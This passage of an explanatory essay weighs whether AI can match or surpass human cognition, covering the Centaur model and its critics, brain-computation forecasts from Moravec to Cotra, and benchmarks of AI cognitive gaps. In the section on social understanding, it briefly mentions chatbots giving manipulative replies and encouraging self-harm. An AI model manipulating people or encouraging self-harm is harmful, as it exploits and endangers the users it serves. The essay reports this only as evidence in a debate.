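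The result with three slot machines is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model scored 0.98 and random guessing would score about 1.10, which is hardly worse. Binz and colleagues had set the specialised model's parameters using a game with two machines. They also tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data, and it again predicted people's choices better than Llama did.

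In a harder test, Centaur played on its own, using its earlier choices as the record. In a two-machine game it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, some runs followed the simple strategy, some the planning strategy and some a mixture, similar to the variation among human players.

Binz and colleagues then used the numbers that Centaur computes internally to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people who were scanned while playing the two-step task. These predictions were better than ones based on Llama's internal numbers, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second set of scans, of five people reading 1,000 sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007, which was barely statistically significant.

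### Prediction without mechanisms

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur's developers presented it in a 2024 preprint as the first true unified model of human cognition. The version in *Nature* is more modest and describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as the "next step" for research.

Orr and colleagues doubt that this step is possible. They think Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it includes no account of the mental mechanisms that produce the behaviour. A theory of those mechanisms rules out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. But a model like Centaur could learn to predict invented data in which they do, so its success on real data doesn't explain why human memory fades.

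This objection seems right about explanation, but one of the critics' supporting arguments is weaker. They point out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, which would make it easy to memorize the choices. But Binz and colleagues trained only the added parameters, roughly ten per choice, and tested the model on people whose choices were not in its training data.

The two teams also disagree about whether Centaur meets twelve criteria for a theory of the mind, derived from the work of the psychologist Allen Newell. Binz and colleagues wrote in their supplementary material that Centaur was the first model to satisfy most of them. Orr and colleagues gave it an unqualified yes only for using language. They gave it a qualified yes for using a great deal of knowledge, because they questioned whether "knowledge" was the right word, and for coping with the unexpected,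 which they found hard to judge without evidence independent of its training. Much of the disagreement is about learning. Orr and colleagues deny that Centaur learns from its surroundings as a person does, because its parameters stay fixed after training.

### Three ways to add

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) treats Centaur as a clear case where people may commit the ascription fallacy, which means inferring a humanlike mental process from humanlike output alone.

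Addition shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. One method adds the digits column by column and carries a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. A faulty version never carries. A third method starts at the first number and counts up one at a time.

| Sum | Columns with carrying | Columns without carrying | Counting up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 31 + 52 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 345 + 512 | 857 | 857 | 857 |
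| 27 + 45 | 72 | 62 | 72 |

An examiner who set only the first three sums could not tell the methods apart from the answers. The fourth sum reveals the faulty method. Counting up always gives the right answer, so no sum can reveal it that way, but it takes 512 steps on the third sum, while the column method takes three. Psychologists therefore study both errors and response times.

Centaur's training makes the problem worse, because it rewarded the model for matching human choices, whatever mechanism produced the match. The match is still some evidence of how the model works. For instance, Centaur also predicted people's choices in a game about magic carpets, which counts against the idea that it had merely memorized what people do in games about spaceships. Each new test can rule out some mechanisms, and critics have looked for tests that would show Centaur doesn't use the same mechanism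 as people.

### Tests with the task removed

One possible shortcut is to ignore the task and look for habits in a person's earlier choices. Suppose that a participant with two options repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A predictor that knew only this habit would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

which is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage did come from such sequences. It beat specialised models even when they gave it no task at all, but did worse than them on some other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

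Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. In one of these, participants learned which trees grow well in which garden from how leafy and branchy they were. Liu and Ding altered the text that Centaur received in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
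- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of choices.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of the four when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

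The order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The participants had never received that order, and the record showed them pressing other keys. Even a system that understood the order perfectly would predict other keys if its job was to predict what the person pressed next. Deleting the instructions still left clues to the task, such as how many points each tree earned. The test with only the choices is more convincing, because it removed all information about the task. It shows that on some tasks Centaur can beat the specialised models using only patterns in people's choices. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was also using information about the task.

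Live Science asked Binz's team about these findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the wider research programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted. Ding said the work was not meant to deny Centaur's value.

Other researchers found ways in which Centaur differs from people. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that its developers never subjected it to severe tests and that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*, that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits when Bowers's team tested its short-term memory. People usually recall about seven. Centaur's reaction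 times also differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a test of Centaur on a card-sorting task. Players must work out a sorting rule by trial and error, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule or lose track of the right one. Centaur, which had not been trained on this task, made both errors much more often than people did, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better. Centaur therefore handles unfamiliar experiments less consistently than the results in *Nature* suggest.

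### The LAPITHS score

Da Pelo and colleagues wanted a measure that would not depend on output alone. They call their framework LAPITHS, after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth. It scores a model from 0 to 1 in three respects and combines them:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance

Structure measures whether the model works the way people do according to psychological theory, generality measures how many kinds of ability it covers, and performance measures how well it matches human behaviour. On the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.17 for structure, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for performance, which gives a plausibility of 0.42.

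The structure score covers four features of human players. Centaur got credit for one of them, keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. It got no credit for having a working memory as small as a human's, adjusting its estimates after each reward, or planning by combining the probability of each flight with the value of each planet.

These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Changing the weights by 30% moves the total between 0.32 and 0.51. Half of the generality score is for sensing and moving, so a text-only model can score at most 0.5 on it. More importantly, Da Pelo and colleagues denied Centaur credit for planning because its design has no explicit planning component, but they did not look inside the trained network to see whether it had learned to do the calculation anyway. The low score measures how much Centaur's design differs from psychologists' theories,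 but it doesn't establish what Centaur computes.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's results are easy to reproduce. They gave five general language models, with no special training, a file describing the rewards in the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51, though they calculated the two sets of scores differently. They then retested two of the models without the information about which choices would pay off on the current trial, which human players don't have when they choose. Those models scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. Most of the models' match with human choices had come from information that the players lacked, so the experiment gives little reason to think that Centaur's result is easy to reproduce without it.

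Da Pelo and colleagues' brain comparison has a similar weakness. They asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision, and the results correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. Centaur's best correlation was about 0.37. But the prompt included an example of a typical pattern, and a model could do well by repeating it, since some regions are always more active than others. Centaur had to predict how the activity within each region varied. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not comparable, but the results do show that a high correlation with brain activity can be easy to achieve, depending on what one correlates.

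Da Pelo and colleagues are more persuasive about response times. People take longer over choices they are unsure about, and Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's uncertainty predicted these delays better than other models' did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that any model that predicts choices well will also show where people are unsure. The result therefore follows from Centaur's accuracy in predicting choices, and adds little evidence about how it arrives at its predictions.

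Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend judging such claims one capacity at a time and separating what a system does from the capacity people credit it with. On that approach, there is good evidence that Centaur can predict choices in many text-based experiments. The evidence that it has human memory is weak, and whether it plans as people do remains open.

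### Makeism

Even if future engineers removed every difference that the critics found, psychologists might still lack a theory of the mind. If engineers trained a network to behave exactly like a particular person, they might have two systems they could not explain. Da Pelo and colleagues recall Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Van Rooij and colleagues use the term makeism for the belief, which many people would hold, that building a mind suffices to explain it. They accept computationalism but think it was a mistake to infer makeism from it. One can agree with them on this point without accepting their Ingenia Theorem.

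Building a model of human behavior can still help researchers understand it. A psychologist who writes a program by hand has to specify every step, which exposes gaps in a vague theory. Nobody writes the steps of a trained network, but researchers can record everything that happens inside it, change one part and run it again, which they cannot do with a person. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to generate hypotheses about people and to try out experiments before recruiting volunteers.

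In one example, the team used an earlier experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule was missing some predictable part of people's choices.

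The team then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In these cases, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert. For example, if only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B, counting positive ratings favours B by two to one. If the experts' ratings have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, A wins by 1 to 0.75. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two methods, and the new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

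This is one experiment with fewer than 100 participants, but it shows how a model can be useful without being an explanation. Centaur helped by showing where the earlier formula was wrong, but the explanation was the short formula, which a psychologist can read, test and reject.

### Why a perfect copy would not surpass people

A perfect version of Centaur would support step 2 more strongly than any existing model does, though the ascription fallacy would still be possible. It would give little support to step 4, the move to superintelligence, because a model that always chose as people do would forget the eighth digit, accept the same bad bets and miss the same chess moves. Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Minitaur, which predicted people less reliably in unfamiliar experiments, so the added size made the model match people more closely rather than surpass them.

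Predicting human choices perfectly would be superhuman in one respect, because no person can foresee everyone else's choices. It would be very useful to someone who wanted to manipulate voters or customers. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, and a model that can predict a scientist's next guess can't necessarily make a better one.

Centaur's failures are equally weak evidence about step 4. It recalled far more digits than people can, and it made more mistakes than they do at card sorting. Both results count against calling it humanlike, but only the card sorting mistakes are a flaw that an engineer trying to build a superior machine would want to fix.

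## Comparisons between brains and computers

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on people's choices, but computer scientists who expect machines to overtake people more often start from the brain. Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced general intelligence in a brain that runs on about 20 watts, less power than many laptops use. Engineers can plan ahead and learn from each other's mistakes, so these computer scientists argue that engineers can build general intelligence too, and need not stop at the human level.

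### The brain as an existence proof

The first half of this argument is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an example. Its only premise is that the brain produces intelligence by physical means, which even Dreyfus and Penrose granted. If this is true, then some arrangement of matter has general intelligence.

Birds similarly proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but they did not give engineers a workable method, since aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Birds also gave no indication of when flight would be achieved, and Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that people foresaw flying machines but did not predict that they would arrive in 1903. Nor could engineers have worked out a jet's top speed from the speed of a falcon.

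The human brain rules out any ceiling on intelligence below the human level. The case that intelligence can go higher needs other evidence, such as the speed of computer hardware and the ease of copying software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows at its temperature. By that estimate, a machine could do the same computation with far less energy, but it would not necessarily think better.

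The 20-watt figure also covers only the running of a developed brain. It leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain and the years that parents and teachers spent educating the person. Even a child with an excellent brain would not learn algebra if they grew up without other people.

### Estimates from Moravec to Carlsmith

To predict when machines might match human intelligence, forecasters have tried to estimate how much computing the brain does. They usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, each an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later estimated 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

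*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to answer that question. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation.

The first way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count its synapses and the signals they pass. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. If a computer needs between one and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second to reproduce them all.

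The second method, Moravec's, takes a brain region whose work machines can already do and scales up the computing power they need for it to the size of the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

The third sets an upper limit from the energy supply. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one binary digit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so the brain can pay for at most

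20 ÷ (3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>

erasures a second. If each operation needs at least one erasure, the brain cannot be doing more operations than that. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, works from the amount of information that brain cells send each other.

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed. Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

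These are estimates of sufficient hardware "given the right software", which is a big assumption. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Ten of them, costing about $100,000, would have reached Carlsmith's central estimate, but nobody had a program that would have made them as intelligent as a person.

### A lifetime of computation

Moravec expected human-level machines in about 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level machines did not follow. One omission from his forecast was the computation needed for training. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label a picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many.

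Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considers several quantities from biology as possible guides, or anchors. The simplest is the computation a brain does while growing up. A person takes about 32 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, to become fully productive, so the sum is

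10<sup>15</sup> operations a second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Developers passed that total some time ago. Among the notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI tracks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training computation, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations according to Our World in Data, or about 940 times the total for a human lifetime. Larger training runs may exist, since about half of the notable models in the data have no estimate, including many of the newest.

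The number of lifetimes depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Astra's training equals about 94,000 lifetimes at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and about nine at the top, 10<sup>17</sup>. At 10<sup>21</sup>, it would equal less than a thousandth of one lifetime.

On the central estimate, a machine has used as much computation as a human brain performs in hundreds of lifetimes, yet it still differs from a person. It outplays most people at unfamiliar games, while similar models have had trouble with some questions that children can answer. So matching the brain's number of operations is not enough to produce a humanlike mind. This could be because the estimate for the brain is too low, because present training methods waste most of their computation, or because evolution did much of the work of producing a human mind before birth. The models may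 also lack something that more computation of the same kind will never supply. This calculation cannot show which explanation is correct.

The number of operations does not closely track ability either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models were trained with less than a ninth of the computation used for Astra.

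### Cotra's forecast

Cotra never thought that 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a human lifetime's worth, would be enough. Models already needed far more data than a person, and engineered things usually take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. If a lifetime's worth had been enough, some company could have trained a transformative system cheaply, and probably would have. She therefore raised the middle of the estimate a thousandfold, and still gave the lifetime anchor little credence.

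The computation done by all the animals in our evolutionary history is at the other extreme. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm, that its brain did 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second, and that 10<sup>21</sup> of these animals were alive at any time. Together they did 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or 10<sup>41</sup> operations in total.

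Cotra gave most weight to an anchor between the two, which estimates the computation needed to train a neural network comparable in size to the brain, using current methods and as many examples as a network of that size would need. The total depends on how long the system must act before it can tell whether it has done well, which might be a second for choosing a word and years for running a company.

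| Anchor | Operations needed | Compared with GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup> | about a thousandth |
| One lifetime, with Cotra's allowance | 10<sup>27</sup> | about the same |
| Training a brain-sized network | 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> | ten thousand to a hundred billion times as much |
| All of animal evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | a hundred trillion times as much |

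Cotra combined these anchors with one based on the size of the genome, then estimated when somebody could afford the computation. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the resulting forecast in *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects all these anchors. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing them seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either one computes. In his view, the computation that AGI requires falls as its builders learn more, and measuring the brain can't show how fast.

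A fair reply to the comparison with energy is that operations are closer than watts to the work of solving a problem, and that for years developers have found that networks improve fairly predictably with more training computation. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that this part of Cotra's forecast held up well. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make the calculations irrelevant, but Alexander thinks none has appeared yet.

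But Alexander now thinks the forecast's central date looks much too late, for a reason that partly vindicates Yudkowsky. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year. The actual gain was about 200%. Combined with growth in computing itself, this multiplied effective computation by 10.7 a year, compared with about 3.6 in the forecast. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 50,000. An analyst who put the newer figures into an updated version of Cotra's model got a date of about 2030.

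Alexander also found that the choice of anchor mattered little, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. So the date in a forecast based on the brain depended mostly on the growth rates, and the rate Cotra got most wrong was a measure of what engineers know. This objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's more modest use of the brain. If 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are enough to match a brain, lack of hardware is no longer a good reason to think human-level machines impossible.

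### Words heard and words read

People need far less language than models do to learn to use it. The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is more than 2,000 such childhoods. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model that Binz and colleagues turned into Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is over 100,000. (Cotra puts GPT-3's text at only 100 lifetimes, but those are lifetimes of 32 years spent reading without a break.)

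A child also sees and handles things, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much visual data as a large language model gets from text. Visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words, though, since children born blind also learn to talk.

A better reply is that evolution did part of the child's learning. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, separate objects, simple physics and the structure of language, while a language model starts from random numbers. A fair comparison would have to count some of evolution's trials as part of the child's training.

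However, anything babies inherit through evolution has to fit into the genome. Cotra cites 750 megabytes for a mammal's genome, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The 70 billion parameters of the Llama model behind Centaur take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, nearly 200 times as much. Babies therefore cannot have inherited anything like a trained language model. They could have inherited a good way of learning and some useful starting assumptions, the kind of inductive bias that Guerzhoy says every learner needs.

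This helps explain why children learn so quickly, but it doesn't show that machines must learn more slowly. If a few hundred megabytes are enough to make a fast learner, engineers might find something equally compact. They have already made some progress. In BabyLM's first year, the winning entry was trained on 100 million words and beat some models trained on trillions of words in tests of grammar and comprehension. Much of a large model's training text goes towards learning law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child knows.

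In step 4, the move to superintelligence, slow learning matters most where data are scarce. A model that needs 1,000 times as many examples as a person can still surpass people at programming, because there is plenty of code to learn from and a computer can check the model's attempts. It would be at a disadvantage in a field where each experiment takes a year.

### Spikes, synapses and learning rules

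Many neuroscientists think artificial networks resemble brains too loosely to support any of these comparisons. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a book chapter by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, collects their main objections and replies to them.

Real nerve cells communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, while artificial ones pass along continuous numbers. Real cells and synapses are also far more complicated. Agüera y Arcas answers both points with theorems showing that a large enough network of simple units can approximate a network of complex ones, but the theorems don't establish how large the network must be. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a single, realistically simulated cell from the cortex. If such detail matters to thinking, the computing power needed to match the brain could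 lie towards the top of Carlsmith's range or above it.

Another objection is that nerve cells have no obvious way to learn by backpropagation, the method engineers use to train networks. Backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the network. Researchers have since devised similar rules that cells could follow, and Agüera y Arcas reports some evidence of such rules in the brain, though nobody yet knows how the brain works out each connection's contribution.

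The objection Agüera y Arcas finds strongest concerns layout. The image-recognition networks that people most often compare with the visual system pass signals one way through dozens or hundreds of layers, while the visual cortex has only a few layers and many connections that run backwards. He accepts the difference but points out that a network with feedback can use the same layer repeatedly, so 100 steps in time can do the work of 100 layers. Such a network can also produce an answer early when speed matters, just as a person may jump at a shape in the bushes before seeing that it is a house cat.

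Later research has undermined some supposed differences between brains and computers. In 2018 researchers found that subtly altered pictures could make image-recognition networks give absurd answers, which many people took as proof that the networks work nothing like animal vision. In 2022 other researchers found that similar pictures could mislead the visual system of primates.

These objections are mainly about whether machines are humanlike, so they weaken step 2, the claim of a shared ability. They also give a reason to distrust any argument that infers a shared mechanism from a match with brain activity, such as Centaur's. They weaken step 4 much less, because a machine that learns by a rule no nerve cell could follow may still learn well.

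### Language and reasoning in the brain

Research on how the brain separates language from other kinds of thinking seems to bear directly on language models. Evelina Fedorenko and other neuroscientists have scanned people while they read sentences and while they did other mental tasks. A network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds strongly to language but hardly at all to arithmetic or logic puzzles, which use other areas. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what caused an event. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought does not require it.

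In 2025 Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI, argued in *The Verge* that because language is not the same as thought, companies cannot expect to reach intelligence by building ever larger language models.

The finding that some patients can reason without language is well supported, and it shows that thought can exist without language, but it does not follow that a system trained on language must lack thought. The name "language model" describes what the system reads and writes, and people use all of their brain to produce what it reads. A proof or a chess commentary is a product of reasoning as well as grammar, so a network that has to predict the next line of a proof will do better if it can work out what follows. By 2026 language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which would be very hard to do with grammar alone.

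The argument also assumes that abilities must divide up in a machine as they do in a person. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched language models for specialized units, using the kind of test that neuroscientists use to locate the language areas in a person's brain. They found units that responded selectively to language, and switching these off made the models much worse at language tasks. They also found units specialized for reasoning in some models but not in others.

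The brain research does support a narrower warning against judging a machine's reasoning by its fluency. Language and reasoning are separate in people, so someone can speak fluently and reason badly. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, have urged researchers to test the two separately in machines. A chatbot's good prose is evidence that it has mastered language, but finding out whether it can reason requires giving it problems to solve.

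## Testing machines across the range of human abilities

Step 3, the claim that a machine has general intelligence, covers all human abilities, not only language and reasoning. Language models now prove theorems and write good prose, so critics have turned to abilities that people use every day but AI companies seldom test.

### What critics say machines lack

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) gives the fullest recent list of proposed gaps in AI abilities. It argues that AI systems have trouble learning from experience over a lifetime, knowing their own limits, changing strategy when one fails, understanding people, modelling the physical world and thinking of new explanations. Other critics add that language models have no body. The evidence for some of these gaps is much stronger than for others.

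The evidence that machines fall short of people is strongest for lasting learning. A teenager can learn to drive in a dozen hours and still be able to drive years later. A language model can pick up a rule within one conversation, but its parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it does not retain the rule unless the software around it saves notes. Developers can train the model again, but this takes a great deal of data and can make the model forget things it knew. This gap follows from how companies build and run the models, so we don't need test scores to establish it.

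Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and it includes knowing one's own limits. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to write a web page for practising chess endgames, with three positions in which a single move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code for a board with draggable pieces, but none could do the whole task reliably, usually because the chess positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check, which the rules do not allow. The models could have checked the positions with existing chess software. When the researchers pointed out such errors to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept trying the same approach. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces, but would at least have checked that people could use the page to practise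 endgames.

Those models are now a year old, and the researchers expected later ones not to have this fault. Newer models still miss subtler problems in their own work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result and thought it would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. This is one user's experience, and Mollick admits that vague instructions or a difference in taste may partly explain the problems.

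The evidence on flexibility has changed quickly. In August 2026, Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC puzzles as a case where people soon work out what to do and models struggle. A month later, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on the hardest version. Mineault and colleagues also cite studies in which models persist with a failing strategy, so the gap between people and models may have narrowed but not closed.

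The evidence on machines' social understanding is thin and mixed. Mineault and colleagues point to manipulative replies from chatbots and to cases where chatbots encouraged self-harm. These failures are serious but not clearly failures of understanding, since a manipulator may understand people very well. GPT-4.5's success at passing for a person suggests some social skill, at least in a short chat.

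Mineault and colleagues judge that AI systems' models of the world, for example of what happens when somebody pushes a cup off a table, are incomplete at best and wrong at worst. Tests that use only words can't easily check this, because a language model has read about falling cups many times. The ability to produce new explanations is also hard to test, because people seldom produce them. AI systems have made original discoveries in mathematics, but a computer can check every attempt in that field, which isn't possible for a new theory in history.

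Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that manual dexterity is effortless for people but difficult for machines. Whether poor dexterity counts against a machine's intelligence depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence does not require a body, and Mollick's working definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, it is unclear how much of a surgeon's skill counts.

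### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault and colleagues attribute these gaps to the training data, most of which records what people wrote or did but not the thinking that produced it. An essay on the internet seldom comes with the drafts its writer threw away, or a note of when the writer realized that the argument didn't work. A model that learns from finished essays therefore gets little practice at noticing a bad draft. Mineault and colleagues use the term "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. The name comes from the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity.

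They argue that companies neglect the same functions when testing their models. They collected the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when launching three models in late 2025, and sorted them using a published list that ranks human abilities by how far AI has mastered them. Nearly all the benchmarks tested abilities in the middle of that list, such as planning and logical reasoning. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires flexibility, and a customer-support test that requires some social understanding. The count is approximate because a language model did the sorting.

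They also looked for signs of poor self-monitoring in long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, and a solver gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake. The chance of finishing is p<sup>n</sup>. If p is 99%, the chance is 90% for ten steps but 37% for 100. A solver that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better on long tasks than this formula predicts.

One way to measure how well a solver recovers from mistakes is to compare the length of task at which it succeeds 50% of the time with the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The 50% length is about three times as long for a solver that never recovers, about five times as long for leading models since GPT-4, and about 25 times as long for people. By this measure, models are much worse than people at recovering from mistakes, and they have hardly improved since 2023.

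But machines have become much better at avoiding mistakes. GPT-4 completed half of the tasks that take a person four minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from 2026, completed half of those that take 16 hours. In the data that Mineault and colleagues use, people completed half of the 90-minute tasks and about a fifth of the 16-hour ones. A machine can therefore be worse than people at recovering from mistakes and still finish more of the long tasks.

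Mineault and colleagues propose to fill the gap by training models on records of thinking, including eye movements, people's descriptions of their thoughts as they solve problems, and brain recordings made during complex tasks. They suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone and accept that only a trial can show whether the method works. Developers may not need this method, because they can also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. A model that learned to check its work through such training would have gained a human ability without copying it from humans.

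### Google DeepMind's ten abilities

To measure these gaps, researchers would have to give people and machines the same tests across the whole range of human abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a way to do this. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, two of which combine several of the others.

| Ability | What it covers |
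|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, including movement |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or teaching |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
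| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching strategy |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably |

Researchers first test the machine on many tasks for each ability, using tasks that its developers have not seen and that outsiders have checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the machine beats on each ability. The resulting profile of ten numbers shows which abilities the machine has at a human level. It does not show whether the machine performs the tasks the way people do, because Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure only what a system achieves, not how.

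They expect a machine that falls below the human median on any of the ten abilities to struggle in at least some real situations. A machine above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each ability. This is a strict condition, because few people are above average at everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would meet it. The abilities are probably related in people, so the true share would be higher, but a machine that met the condition would still have an unusually even set of strengths.

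A machine that beat 99% of the sample on all ten abilities would not necessarily be superintelligent. A sample of 1,000 adults would probably include no leading mathematicians, and a percentile doesn't measure how far a machine is ahead of the best person. Burnell and colleagues want such a result scrutinized further before anyone draws conclusions from it.

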